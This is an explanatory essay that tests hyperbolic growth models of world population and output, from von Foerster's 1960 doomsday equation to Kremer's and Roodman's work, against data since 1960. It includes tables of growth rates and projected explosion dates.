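Roodman's fit to world population, a gentler curve with a B of 0.56, does better but still fails. It predicts growth of 1.3 percent a year at today's population, about one and a half times the actual rate, but only 0.7 percent at the 1960 population, when growth over the next decade averaged 2.0 percent a year. Since 1960, population has risen 2.7-fold while its growth rate has fallen by more than half, which no positive B can produce.

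### What happened to the 2026 forecast

Von Foerster's equation implied more than 25 billion people by 2020 (Newkey-Burden, 2026, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*). The world reached 8 billion only in November 2022 (DataReportal, *Digital 2026*).

However, the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecast was fairly accurate until about 1993, halfway to doomsday. This was partly luck, because population grew faster than the curve in the 1960s and more slowly in the 1980s, and the two errors nearly canceled. Between 1960 and 1990 the curve rises by 81 percent, and population rose by 77 percent. Anyone watching growth rates could have seen the forecast failing in the 1980s, while the population totals were still close to the curve.

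When B is 1, population doubles each time the time left before the singularity halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, points out that the doubling time was therefore about 33 years in 1960 and should have fallen to about five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025. Demographers objected early on that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The curve passes that limit in the spring of 2025, well before the singularity.

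That objection appears in a *Science* report excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). The report also quotes the public health expert Harold Dorn, who predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability," although that took about three decades.

The stated error of five and a half years extends the forecast range to 2032. That range assumes the law continues to hold and doesn't account for the chance that it would fail, as it did.

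Von Foerster may not have believed the forecast. Rocha (2026), who discussed the forecast paper with him, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat" that would keep population in check. On this reading, von Foerster's paper was a tongue-in-cheek warning against assuming that past trends continue in a system that can regulate itself. Joel Cohen, in Gibbs, criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children.

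### Output since 1960

Roodman's GWP series rises 8.8-fold, from $8.4 trillion in 1960 to $73.6 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. With a B of 0.55, the growth rate should have risen by a factor of 8.8^0.55, or about 3.3. Growth averaged 4.9 percent a year in the 1960s, so it would have reached about 16 percent by 2019.

The 1960s were an unusually good decade, so this comparison is a little unfair. Roodman's preferred curve is a better benchmark:

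| Period | Starting GWP (trillions of 1990 dollars) | Observed growth (% a year) | Roodman's curve (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 8.4 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| 1970–1980 | 13.8 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 20.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 1990–2000 | 27.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| 2000–2010 | 36.8 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| 2010–2019 | 53.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 |

The curve gives a growth rate of 7.1 percent at the 2019 level of output. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.3 percent for 2024 in its *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025), and it expects 3.1 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). So output is growing less than half as fast as the curve implies, even though Roodman fitted the curve to data that already included most of the slowdown.

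Roodman's percentile check shows the same trend. From 1960 on, each observation falls lower in its predicted distribution than the one before. These observations are also low in the stricter version, which predicts each one from earlier data only.

### Falling birth rates

In 1993, when population growth had slipped only from 2.0 to 1.8 percent, Kremer offered an explanation for the slowdown. In his extended model, population growth rises with income while people are poor and falls with income once they are rich. He gives several reasons for the fall, including that higher wages make time spent raising children more expensive and that richer people get more education.

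As population grows, technology improves faster. Income can then stay constant only if population also grows faster, but in this model faster population growth requires higher income. Income therefore rises slowly. Eventually, technology improves so fast that no level of income produces enough population growth to hold income constant. Incomes then rise more quickly, and birth rates fall.

We can roughly check when this should have happened. If population growth can't exceed about 2 percent a year, Kremer's slope of 0.524 points per billion reaches that limit at 3.8 billion people. Growth actually peaked in 1963 (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026, *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*), when there were about 3.2 billion people. That is fairly close, but the 2 percent limit comes from the data. The model explains why growth should peak but doesn't predict how high the peak should be.

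Kremer argued that the slowdown differs from one caused by a plague or a war, because growth fell below the line while people were getting richer. His statistical evidence for a break in 1970 was weak, but the last three decades have mostly confirmed that there was one.

Falling birth rates explain the output slowdown less well. Between the 1960s and the 2010s, annual output growth fell by 1.4 percentage points in Roodman's data, and slower population growth accounts for a little over half of that. But the curve predicts that output growth would rise, reaching 6.0 percent in the 2010s. If population had kept growing at its 1960s rate and income per person had grown as it did, output growth in the 2010s would still have been only 4.3 percent.

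Kremer's model also suggests that income per person should grow faster for a while after birth rates start to fall. Roodman's data show no clear upward trend in this growth rate. It was 3.0 percent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 in the 1970s, 1.3 in the 1980s, 1.6 in the 1990s, 2.5 in the 2000s and 2.4 in the 2010s.

Charles Jones's proposal that each improvement makes the next one harder may explain the slowdown. If he is right, technology can't keep growing at a steady rate unless the number of inventors keeps growing too. With the values Kremer chose to match both modern and historical growth, technology grows by 2 percent a year in the long run if population grows by 1 percent. Statistics Times reports that the UN expects population growth to fall to 0.5 percent by 2046 and below zero by 2084. Technological growth would then head toward 1 percent and eventually toward zero, unless a larger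 share of people went into research or something else made up for the slower growth in inventors.

Roodman is less convinced that population explains steady growth. U.S. population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at an average of about 1.7 percent a year. If the relevant population is everyone who shares ideas, however, U.S. population growth matters much less than world population growth, which rose for most of that time.

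### A new plateau

Someone who thinks history consists of growth regimes can read the output data since 1960 as another flat step. Fitting a line on logarithmic axes to the six periods in the output table gives a B of −0.15, with a standard error of 0.11. This estimate is consistent with exponential growth and far below 0.55, though six observations is a very small sample.

The long, steady rise in U.S. income per person also supports this reading. According to Roodman, the conventional expectation is that growth will settle at 2.5 percent a year or less, because population growth is slowing and fewer countries have room to catch up with the richest ones.

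Population looks more like the arch described earlier than like a flat step. The United Nations (2024) expects it to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly. In the simple arch model, growth is fastest halfway between the old and new ceilings on a logarithmic scale. Growth was fastest at 3.2 billion people, so a new ceiling of 10.3 billion implies an old ceiling of about 1 billion, roughly the world's population in the early nineteenth century. The same arch gives growth of about 0.7 percent today, close to the actual 0.83 percent.

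This match is interesting, but the ceiling is itself a projection based on falling birth rates. Also, the textbook explanation for an arch is crowding, which doesn't fit a slowdown that came with rising incomes.

In Hanson's preferred regime model, output in the industrial regime eventually doubles every 6.3 years, or grows about 11 percent a year. Growth should therefore still be rising toward that rate, rather than leveling off at today's. The slowdown since the 1960s fits both his model and the hyperbolic law poorly.

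His model also allows for another regime after industry. The doubling time fell by a factor of about 246 between hunting and farming, and by about 144 between farming and industry. Another change of that size would cut it to between 9 and 16 days. Roodman observes that a series of such revolutions would also lead to a singularity, even though growth within each regime is exponential. Two past transitions provide very little basis for predicting a third, but they show that someone can reject the hyperbolic line without expecting steady growth.

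### A pause in a longer trend

Finally, the trend may be continuing, with the world below it for a few decades. Roodman finds it hard to rule out that steady modern growth is a "century-scale deviation" from accelerating growth, partly because economists have no simple theory of why growth should be steady. He also says this steady period could be a transition to slower growth.

A pause in growth would have a precedent, since population growth was well below Kremer's line for most of the first millennium and later recovered. But if growth depends on the level, the length of a deviation should be measured in doublings, and by that measure the current one is longer, even though it has lasted only sixty-odd years. Population rose by only 56 percent between AD 1 and 1000, about two-thirds of a doubling. Since 1960, population has gone through about one and a half doublings, and GWP more than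 three. This makes it harder to defend reading the current slowdown as a pause.

It also needs something to end the pause. Roodman (2020) considered artificial intelligence the most plausible cause of a large further increase in output, because machines that could make and carry out effective plans would open major new production possibilities. In Kremer's terms, a richer world could again increase the number of inventors, this time by building machines that can invent. AI is already affecting the economy through investment. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast slightly because economies lifted by the AI investment boom offset those hurt by conflict in the Middle East. The resulting 3.1 percent is still an ordinary growth rate, so any renewed acceleration has yet to appear on the plot.

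### Projected explosion dates

Extending Roodman's preferred fit from 2019 gives a median explosion year of 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Half of the simulated paths reach infinite output by then. In the model, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, but that figure reflects the model's assumptions more than the actual odds.

The date varies with the data:

| Series and period | Median explosion year |
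|---|---|
| GWP from 10,000 BC to 2000, De Long's estimates | 2022 |
| GWP from 10,000 BC to 2000, Roodman's estimates | 2031 |
| GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019 (preferred) | 2047 |
| GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019, annual data after 1950 | 2073 |
| Population from 10,000 BC to 2019 | 2175 |

The first of these dates has already passed. Adding 19 years of data to Roodman's own series moved the projected singularity 16 years later, a delay almost as long as the period added. We would expect a delay like this if the law had stopped describing growth.

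The 2047 date also assumes that growth returns to the curve immediately. The waiting-time formula, 1/(B·g₀), gives about 25 years from 2019 if growth is 7.1 percent. With growth of 3.1 percent and the same B, it gives 59 years from 2026, or about 2085, and even that assumes growth starts accelerating now.

Roodman does not treat 2047 as a literal forecast. He calls the result implausible because it conflicts with both physics and the recent record of fairly steady growth, and he discusses three things the model leaves out:

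- Inventing things and reinvesting output take time. A model that treats them as continuous may work at 1 percent growth a year but not at 1 percent an hour. Correcting this would remove the infinity, but output could still become enormous.
- People would change how much they consume and invest as their circumstances changed radically. The model keeps their behavior fixed.
- Production uses up natural resources, and the energy available on Earth is limited.

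He illustrates the last point with a simulated economy in which production damages the resources it depends on. Output accelerates as before, but then resources collapse and output falls to zero. Since accelerating growth can end this way, the impossibility of infinite output isn't a good reason to reject every model that includes it.

Roodman interprets his results to mean that the world economy may be less stable than standard growth theory suggests, and could either take off or collapse. The explosion date is weak evidence for this, since his one-variable equation is probably too unstable to begin with. The historical record is better evidence, because growth rates have changed several-fold before, and the slowdown since 1960 is another change, one that his model did not predict.
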